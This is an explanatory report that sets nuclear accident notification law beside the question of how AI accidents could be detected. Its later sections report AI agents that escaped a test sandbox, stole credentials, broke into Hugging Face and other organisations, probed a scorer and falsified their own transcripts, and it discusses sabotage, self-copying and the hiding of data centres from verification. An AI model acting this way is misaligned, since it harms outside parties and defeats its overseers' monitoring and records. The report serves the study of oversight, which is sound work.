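On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention on assistance. EUIdeas' *Learning from Chornobyl* (2026) describes this as record time. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and did so on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It now has more than 120 parties, including Russia. But a government can fail to report a large release without clearly violating the convention.

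### What the Convention requires

Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) defines the accidents that a state must report. The accident must involve a facility or activity on a fixed list that belongs to the state party or to someone under its jurisdiction. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the accident must have caused, or be able to cause, an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

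The table shows the list with examples from the earlier cases, some of which happened before the Convention existed.

| Listed facility or activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Any nuclear reactor, wherever it is | Chernobyl, Fukushima, the reactor on Kosmos 954 |
| Nuclear fuel cycle facilities | The reprocessing plant at Mayak |
| Radioactive waste management facilities | The waste tank that exploded at Mayak in 1957 |
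| Transport and storage of nuclear fuel or waste | The train that took naval fuel to Mayak in 2017 |
| Radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and research | A factory that makes iodine-131 |
| Radioisotopes that generate power in space objects | The satellite battery that Russian officials suggested in 2017 |

Article 1 does not list nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover, so reporting a weapons accident is optional. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the Soviet Union, declared that they would report such accidents voluntarily, but their declarations were not legally binding.

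If Article 1 applies, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must then promptly supply the details listed in Article 5, including the facility, the assumed cause, the amount and composition of the release, its effective height, the weather, any monitoring results and the protective measures taken. These details cover most of the source term, which modellers had to estimate from hundreds of air samples in 2017. However, a state has to send only the data it has at the time, and it may send them in confidence.

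The duty to notify falls on the state responsible for the facility. The Convention does not require a country that only detects another state's plume to tell anyone. Article 6 requires a state to answer other countries' questions promptly, but only if that state is already providing information under Article 2, so a government that has reported nothing has no duty under Article 6 to answer.

Under Article 11, states in a dispute must first consult each other. If they have not settled it within a year, either side may take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins, as the Soviet Union did. The Convention contains no penalty for failing to notify other states.

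### How the messages travel

Article 4 requires the IAEA to forward a notification immediately to all parties, its member states, other countries that may be affected and relevant international organisations. Each party must name a contact point available at all hours. Since 2011 these contact points have used USIE, a protected website where governments post standard forms. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre checks the forms and relays them.

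The centre depends heavily on information from the country where the emergency is. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it worked around the clock but tracked radiation levels there through constant contact with the Iranian authorities, according to a statement by the IAEA's director general in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, June 2025* (2025).

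The European Union's system, ECURIE, dates from a 1987 decision and has a different trigger. A member must send an alert when it intends to take measures to protect its own population, even if the radioactivity came from abroad. The European Commission forwards the alert to the other members, which must then report their own measurements and precautions. Since 2001, members have also been able to send voluntary information messages about smaller events. The Atlantic Council's *Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer hypothetical. Europe needs to respond* notes that the system was designed primarily for large-scale air contamination.

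No European government needed to protect its population from the ruthenium in 2017, so none had a duty to send an ECURIE alert. Russia does not belong to ECURIE.

### Warnings about falling satellites

The Convention covers reactors in orbit, but it deals with accidents that have already happened. A failing satellite may give weeks of warning, as Kosmos 954 did. In December 1992 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 47/68, which sets out eleven principles on nuclear power sources in space. Several of these principles address problems that arose in the Kosmos 954 case.

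Principle 5 calls on the launching state to inform the countries concerned as soon as it knows of a malfunction that could bring radioactive material back to Earth. It should supply the data needed to predict where the satellite will fall, the type of power source, and the amount and form of the fuel likely to reach the ground. It should update this information more often as re-entry approaches. In 1978 the Americans and Canadians had to ask Moscow for this kind of information.

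Under Principle 7, countries that track satellites should share what they know with the UN Secretary-General and the country concerned, whereas in 1978 the United States chose which governments to tell. Other principles call for publishing a safety assessment before each launch and for moving any reactor operated in low orbit to a high storage orbit after use.

Principle 9 includes the cost of searching for debris and cleaning it up in the compensation that a launching state owes. Canada's settlement with the Soviet Union had left open whether a state owes those costs. However, the principles are part of a General Assembly resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty does, and they apply only to power sources that supply electricity on board, not to nuclear propulsion.

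### The ruthenium release of 2017

If the ruthenium came from Mayak, the accident met most of the conditions in Article 1. A reprocessing plant is a fuel cycle facility, and radioactive material escaped and crossed several borders. It is harder to say whether the release "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, because the Convention does not define the phrase or set a dose threshold.

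Even a day of breathing Romania's peak concentration, which meant inhaling about 3.5 Bq, gave only a tiny dose. The standard dose coefficient for the least soluble form of ruthenium-106, which gives the highest dose, is 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ Sv per becquerel, so the result is

3.5 × 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.23 µSv.

A person receives that much from natural sources in about forty minutes. IRSN expected some food to exceed legal limits within tens of kilometres of the plant, but the nearest foreign border, with Kazakhstan, is roughly 200 kilometres away. Judged by its actual effects, the release was probably not significant for any other country.

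But Article 1 also covers a release that "may" cross a border and "could" be significant. A state has to notify others immediately, before anyone abroad has measured anything, so it makes more sense to judge the risk by what was known at the time. Staff who had just lost some 250 TBq of ruthenium could not have been sure how much had escaped or where the wind would take it. On this reading, Russia probably had a duty to notify if somebody at the plant or in the government knew of the accident in time. The case for a duty is much weaker if they discovered it only after the plume had dispersed.

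Russia denied that there had been an accident at all, rather than arguing that the release was harmless, and the Convention has no procedure for checking a denial. The IAEA's role is to relay notifications. Only Article 8 provides for the agency to investigate, and only to help a non-nuclear country plan a radiation monitoring system if its neighbour has a nuclear programme and has not joined the Convention. In October 2017 the agency could therefore ask its European members whether they knew of a source, but it had no power to inspect Mayak.

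If the source had been a satellite, as Russia suggested, the duty would still have applied. Isotope batteries in space are on the list, so the state responsible for the satellite would have had to consider notifying the others.

In practice, the state where the accident happened decides whether it has a duty to report. Another government could claim that Russia had broken the Convention, though none appears to have tried. A government making that claim would have to show that the ruthenium came from Mayak and that the release was significant. Because of the Soviet opt-out, it would also need Russia's consent to take the dispute to arbitration or the court under Article 11.

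### Nyonoksa

After the August 2019 explosion, the IAEA contacted Russia, which replied that the Convention did not apply. Webb quotes the emergencies ministry's explanation that the site was not a facility "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy" and that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

The first reason is weak. Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and does not restrict this to peaceful reactors. The word "peaceful" appears only once in the Convention, in the clause on settling disputes. If the device was a reactor, as the fission products in Severodvinsk indicate, Article 1 covered it even if it was part of a missile. Russia could answer that the missile was a weapon and so fell under Article 3, but Article 1 makes no exception for a reactor inside a weapon.

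Rosatom's description of the device as an isotope source would have helped Russia's case, because the Convention covers isotope power sources in space and isotopes for uses such as medicine and industry, but not an isotope source in a missile on Earth. Whether Russia had a duty to notify other states therefore depended partly on whether a chain reaction had occurred, and Russian agencies had the best evidence of that for the first weeks.

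The ministry's second reason is stronger, although natural radiation levels measured after the accident do not rule out that radioactivity had passed through earlier. The rise in Severodvinsk was small and brief, Finland is more than 400 kilometres from Nyonoksa, and the simulated plume moved deeper into Russia. A small reactor that had run only briefly would also have contained far less radioactivity than a power reactor. It is unlikely that the release could have been significant for another country, so Russia probably had no duty to report it.

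The Convention protects other states, so the exposure of the people most affected, Severodvinsk's residents and the doctors in Arkhangelsk, could not by itself create a duty to notify. Russia could still have reported the accident voluntarily, but its answer to the IAEA shows that it chose not to.

### Data from the test-ban stations

The Russian monitoring stations that stopped transmitting after the explosion come under a different treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline after suspected Skyfall missile* quotes deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that sending their data was "entirely voluntary for any country", and his claim had a reasonable legal basis.

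Paragraph 9 of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* commits each "State Party" to cooperate in exchanging data on radionuclides in the air, and requires the network to supply its data to the centre in Vienna. These obligations take effect only when the treaty enters into force. Until then, the stations run provisionally under a commission that the signatories set up in 1996. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but its ratification alone could not bring the treaty into force.

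Signing a treaty has some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Carlson (2019) writes in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that most people take this to rule out nuclear tests, though some disagree. It would be much harder to argue that a few days without data from five stations defeated the treaty's purpose, especially after an accident rather than a test.

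CTBTO also makes separate agreements with the countries that host its stations. It reported that 50 of the 89 host states had signed one by July 2023, and that 42 of these agreements were in force. They help with practical matters such as getting equipment through customs. An agreement may also commit the host to sending data, so Ryabkov's "any country" was probably too broad. A host that had made this commitment could still blame missing data on a technical fault, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

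### The test-ban treaty in 2026

The 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force are essentially all those that had power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted to include every country able to conduct a test. The United States proposed a way to waive the last missing ratifications, but Britain did not support it.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth state is Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga, which is not one of the 44, joined in July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications.

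Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took effect on 3 November 2023. In a letter reproduced in the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), foreign minister Sergei Lavrov confirmed that Russia remained a signatory and would keep taking part in the commission. The Arms Control Association describes the aim as "mirroring" the US position. According to ICAN's *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty CTBT*, the new Russian law removed the ratification article from the 2000 law but kept cooperation with the monitoring system.

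The withdrawal has changed little for Russia's stations. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2023) reported that Russia had promised to keep them all running and share their data. Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in autumn 2026 that Russia was operating its stations and sending the data to Vienna. Russia hosts 32 of the system's 337 planned stations and laboratories, and the last of those 32 was certified after the withdrawal. This cooperation is useful, but Russia also normally ran its stations and shared their data before August 2019.

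Carlson considers several ways to give the whole treaty legal force without the missing ratifications, such as a new treaty or an agreement to apply the present one provisionally. He thinks none is realistic, because the ratifying states would have to agree on it. His more feasible proposals would strengthen only the ban on testing. For example, willing states could provisionally apply Article I, which contains the ban, but this would not oblige any state to send data from a monitoring station.

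If the treaty entered into force, states could also request on-site inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia in autumn 2026. For now, an inspection cannot settle the American accusation that China has tested in secret, which China denies. Even with the treaty in force, inspectors could not visit a plant like Mayak over a suspected leak, because the sole purpose of an inspection is to establish whether a nuclear explosion has taken place.

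## Whether an AI accident would leave a physical signature

An AI accident is harmful or unauthorised behaviour of an AI system that its developer did not intend. The largest AI systems run on tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and turn nearly all of it into heat. Outsiders could notice that a large data centre exists much more easily than they could detect an accident inside it from physical effects, the way Swedish scientists detected the Chernobyl accident. Most published research deals with the easier task of detecting data centres, because it is about how governments could verify a treaty that limits AI development.

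### Finding a data centre from outside

Researchers often measure a data centre's size by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would match its computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). It considers sites of this size mostly detectable from satellite images because of their cooling equipment. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

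Smaller sites look much more ordinary.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | no estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary condensers; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

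The counts are worldwide estimates from 2023, so they miss most of the recent construction. The range for the largest sites is a 70 per cent confidence interval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the same study for a figure of about 500.

The 10 MW limit comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centres in satellite images, and it detected every one above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the method starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods.

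Electricity use is another clue, since a data centre draws a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Even a confirmed data centre may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI work accounted for more than 80 per cent of data centres' power consumption, and they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others.

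Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared images particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat all satellite images, including infrared ones, as only a supplement that a determined state could circumvent. Infrared images seem promising for monitoring a company that isn't trying to hide anything, but only a supplement for monitoring a state that is.

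In practice, finding AI computing sites depends heavily on public documents. The research organisation Epoch AI searched only for large sites, using building permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites it located hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building.

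### Scattered, buried and submerged sites

A state could avoid the 10 MW limit by dividing the chips among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split between 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. Training one model across all of them would be less efficient, but they think a government could afford even a 30 per cent increase in cost.

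An underground site would hide its cooling equipment from satellites, but seismic sensors can pick up vibration from compressors and fans below ground. The sensors must be nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. Damping the machinery could prevent detection. A site with its own generators would also be missing from the utility's records.

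Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a site on the seabed with 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. The warming of the water depends on how much of it flows past:

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing).

With 200 MW, a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, a current of 0.17 metres per second, a width of 100 metres and mixing over 10 metres, the result is

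200,000,000 / (4,000,000 × 0.17 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.3 °C.

The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by about that much, and most coastal currents are faster, which would dilute the heat further. The method would work better in a lake, where a similar calculation gives a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C.

Sound is slightly more useful. The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a hydrophone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so foreign monitors would probably have to enter them to hear it. They would then have to distinguish the hum from that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which produce the same frequencies.

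Construction would be easier to notice than operation, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the required power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a better hiding place.

These difficulties matter a great deal for a treaty, but less for accidents at well-known companies. An AI accident can happen in a data centre whose address is public, just as Mayak's location was publicly known in 2017.

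### What would change outside the building

The next table covers five kinds of accident. The power figures assume 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server, which matches Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s.

| Accident | Physical change outside | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system sabotages code | None | Normal operation |
| A model copies itself elsewhere | More light pulses in a data cable; perhaps 40 kilowatts of extra load at the destination | Ordinary data traffic and a small computer room |
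| An AI system uses 1,000 chips without permission | At most 1.3 MW of extra load and heat; none if the chips were already busy | A slightly busier day |
| The developer cuts the power in an emergency | Load falls by up to the site's full consumption, and the cooling equipment stops | A grid fault, maintenance or a crashed program |
| An AI system causes harm through a laboratory or machine it controls | A fire, a chemical release, an infection or a collision | An ordinary industrial or laboratory accident |

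Sabotage would be the hardest to detect physically. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating tools and computers) hides a flaw in its developer's software. Writing the flaw takes no more electricity than writing correct code. The damage may be serious, but it consists of information and can stay on the developer's own computers.

A model that copied itself would send information out of the building, but nothing that anyone could collect from the air. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, would occupy two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about 27 minutes. The copy would need about 25 H100s just to hold it in memory, so it might run on four servers with eight chips each. They would draw about 40 kilowatts, less than half the load of the smallest site in the first table, which already has no distinctive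 appearance. Any useful evidence would be in network and computer records, as with the intrusions by AI agents in 2026.

Unauthorised computing uses electricity, but the amount may be tiny compared with the site's normal consumption. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, putting a thousand idle chips to unauthorised use would add at most 1 per cent. Even sensors inside the building might miss this. Baker and colleagues propose measuring the chips' power draw and comparing it with the work the operator has declared. They warn that keeping errors small might require one sensor for every chip, and that the method suits cases where a small share of undeclared work is acceptable. Similarly, Wasil and colleagues consider monitoring from abroad poorly suited to finding violations in software.

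An emergency shutdown would cause the largest change. Scher and Thiergart suggest that outsiders could confirm that a data centre is off from its power draw, what they know of its backup generators, or possibly thermal images. These methods would be good for checking an announced shutdown but much weaker for discovering an unannounced accident. The developer may also stop a dangerous model by ending its program and giving the chips other work, which would hardly change the power draw.

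If an AI system controlling laboratory equipment mixed the wrong chemicals and released a gas, nearby instruments might identify the gas and help locate the building. They could not show whether an AI system, a careless chemist or a faulty valve caused the release. Investigators would need the laboratory's records to determine that.

### The lost load in Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disappeared from the grid almost simultaneously in Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. The cause was a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects power lines from surges. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, describes the event.

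The broken arrester caused a lasting fault on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches tried to reconnect the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. Each fault briefly lowered the voltage nearby, so the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power.

Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls the logic behind this "3 strikes you're out". A data centre can run on its batteries through one dip and then return to the grid, but several dips in quick succession cause its equipment to keep it off the grid. At many sites, staff then have to switch the supply back by hand. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres disconnected and the load stayed off the grid for hours.

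Nothing had gone wrong with the computing. POWER Magazine points out that the resulting grid disturbance would not appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log. An AI accident, by contrast, could easily appear as a serious problem in the developer's logs without disturbing the grid.

The event was one of several. PJM, the region's grid operator, counts another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025, though NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The largest so far came at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a line fault. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) attributes it to how data centres respond to voltage dips. PJM brought supply and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes. Cryptocurrency mines also shed load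 after ordinary faults, and NERC (2026) has published a separate review of them.

The effect on the grid's frequency is the closest that a data centre comes to producing a plume. When load disappears, generators briefly supply too much power and speed up, so anyone with a suitable meter can measure the change at a wall socket hundreds of kilometres away. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60. If the effect is proportional to the lost load, a drop of 100 MW would raise the frequency by only

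0.047 × 100 / 1,500 ≈ 0.003 hertz.

A 100 MW drop in a data centre's power demand would change the frequency of a large grid by less than its normal variation. Engineers can estimate where a big disturbance began by comparing when different meters detected it, but a drop of this size would usually be too small to locate this way. Only the data centre, the local utility and the grid operator would know about it.

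### How much a drop of 100 megawatts would reveal

Suppose a utility employee notices that a data centre's power draw has suddenly dropped from its normal 200 MW to 100 MW. The chance that an AI accident is responsible depends on how often accidents cause such drops and how often other events do. All the numbers in this table are assumptions, since nobody has published such rates.

| Cause | Drops per year | Share lasting over a day | Long drops per year |
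|---|---|---|---|
| A program ends or crashes and leaves chips idle | 50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| Maintenance or equipment failure | 4 | 50% | 2.00 |
| A grid fault | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Emergency shutdown after an AI accident | 0.05 | 80% | 0.04 |

The last row assumes one emergency shutdown every 20 years. The probability that a particular drop comes from an AI accident is then

0.05 / (50 + 4 + 1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.0009,

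or about 1 in 1,100. If the load stays low for more than a day, most crashes and grid faults drop out of the comparison, and the probability becomes

0.04 / (0.50 + 2.00 + 0.05 + 0.04) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1 in 65. Maintenance now accounts for most of the remaining cases. Even if the employee could rule out crashes and grid faults completely, the probability would rise only to 2 per cent. For a long drop to be as likely to come from an accident as from anything else, this one site would need more than three emergency shutdowns a year.

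The figure in the first row is probably not too high. Teague and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3, which used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Chips in such a job work in step, so a single failure can leave all of them waiting. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many of these pauses would be brief, and operators can smooth the load, so the example assumes far fewer large drops.

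Grid operators would have trouble setting better numbers. In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and similar loads. It had found that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of the 33,282 MW of data-centre load it reviewed would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Without such predictions, operators will find it hard to recognise an abnormal response.

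Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November 2026. New rules may help a little if they keep data centres connected through ordinary grid faults, because sudden drops in load would then be rarer and each one somewhat more informative. They would change little in the example, where grid faults cause only a small share of the drops.

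A simultaneous drop at several sites of one company, on separate grids, would be much stronger evidence that something had happened to its software, because a local fault could not cause it. But the cause could be a faulty update rather than an AI accident, so the drop would be as ambiguous as the silence of the Russian stations in 2019.

The absence of a drop in load would be even less informative. Four of the five kinds of accident in the earlier table can happen without reducing the load, and the fifth would reduce it only if the developer noticed the accident and decided to cut the power.

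### How this differs from fallout

Radioactive material escapes from a damaged reactor whether or not the operator allows it, and that escape is a large part of the accident. A data centre also gives off heat that the operator cannot contain, but it does so every day, and an AI accident need not increase the amount. The harmful part of an AI accident is information, which leaves mainly through cables that the operator can monitor or disconnect.

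Fallout also lasts long enough for people to examine it later. Chemists published new results in 2020 from a Vienna filter that had collected ruthenium in 2017. By contrast, a data centre's heat disperses within hours and the grid's frequency recovers within minutes, leaving only meter and camera records. The utility may keep the meter records, but if a data centre generates its own electricity, the company under suspicion may own the only meter. Outsiders would then depend on the company for data, as they depended on Russia's Defence Ministry after Nyonoksa.

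The most important difference is that the mix of isotopes in fallout reveals its origin, while electricity use reveals much less about what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues think that power measurements may help distinguish training a model from its everyday use, but that they are too coarse to identify particular kinds of training. Training a model with a hidden flaw could take the same chips, the same time and almost exactly the same power as training one without it.

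## Whether an AI accident would leave traces in other people's computers

A data centre's power use and heat reveal almost nothing about an accident inside it. But an AI agent that enters somebody else's computers leaves records there, and the owner can find them without the developer's help. This happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, though it did not yet know whose agent it was. Four days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that its own agents were responsible.

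### What each company knew

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws, when they escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They were active in Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed them through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company also promised that serious alerts would in future reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response, as a weekend had in Sweden in 1986.

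The table combines Hugging Face's disclosure with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | – |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | – |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, repair it and resume testing | – |
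| 11–13 July | No alarm about the intrusion | Intrusion under way; detected at about the end of this period |
| 16–17 July | Learns of the intrusion and asks whether its own data are affected | Announces the intrusion; does not know which model was involved |
| 19 July | An alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own systems; staff see no link to Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and calls Hugging Face | Confirms that the same credentials were stolen from it |

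OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July. It had information about the agents' behaviour more than six weeks before the intrusion, but apparently did not know its own agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. Its question of 17 July supports this, because OpenAI would have had little reason to ask as an ordinary customer if it had suspected its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

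OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it already understood the accident.

### How the traces led to OpenAI

By 16 July, Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that the attacker was an autonomous system, apparently built on software for security research. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released, but Hugging Face thought the underlying model might be a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anybody can download and run without restrictions. The evidence indicated the kind of source fairly well, much as the ruthenium on European filters indicated a reprocessing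 plant, but it did not identify the owner.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a longer timeline released later, in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Many of the details came from a computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The agents had used this computer, which belonged to a customer of another firm's cloud service, as a base, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. If somebody had wiped the computer first, the timeline would have been much less detailed.

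OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered the connection. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an account on a third service where the agents had stored files.

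Credentials are long random strings, so two companies are very unlikely to have found the same ones by coincidence. But the agents had stored files where outsiders could read them, so OpenAI's agents might have copied credentials that a different attacker had stolen. A server name is more specific, but an attacker can plant a false one or route traffic through someone else's machine. OpenAI's internal records of what its agents had done settled who was responsible.

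Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name alone. OpenAI's report does not record when Hugging Face found the name, or whether anyone there had recognised its importance before the call. But OpenAI could have denied responsibility by arguing that an intruder had misused its server. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's records to rule that out, just as they would have needed Mayak's records in 2017.

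### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also brought in outside experts. The security company CrowdStrike helped check its main findings. Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have counted the agents from its own logs, because many shared the same routes and credentials.

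Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with Hugging Face about the agents' motive. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and they concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A victim's logs can show which files an intruder opened, but an intruder with either aim might open the same files.

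The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. Agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors and graders ultimately use. Both findings can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record, but investigators would then need access to that record.

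The investigation's terms also limited what it could establish. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not investigate how OpenAI had responded to the accident, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

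According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators in a fuller inquiry should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Narrower early inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. The developer controls all of this access.

### Other accidents in 2026

Hugging Face was unusual in going public first. The next table lists its case with three other accidents from OpenAI's report and one that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026) covered the Anthropic accident in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

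| Accident | Date | Who made it public | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | OpenAI | August |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | 26 June–4 July | OpenAI | August |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| OpenAI agents attack OpenAI's own test systems | 19 July | OpenAI | August |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | from April | Anthropic | 30 July |

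An outsider made one of the five accidents in the table public, and three of the others became known only because of that one. OpenAI investigated the events of May and June so thoroughly because of Hugging Face. One in five is not an estimate of how often outsiders would detect an accident, because the table omits accidents that nobody detected or disclosed.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported in September that an agent had also got past the controls on an Australian government website for health insurance statistics, though no patient records were found. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions this incident alongside agents that reached a research organisation's private data and changed a third party's database. A statistics website exists to serve automated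 requests from strangers, so its owner may find it harder than most to recognise an unusual visitor.

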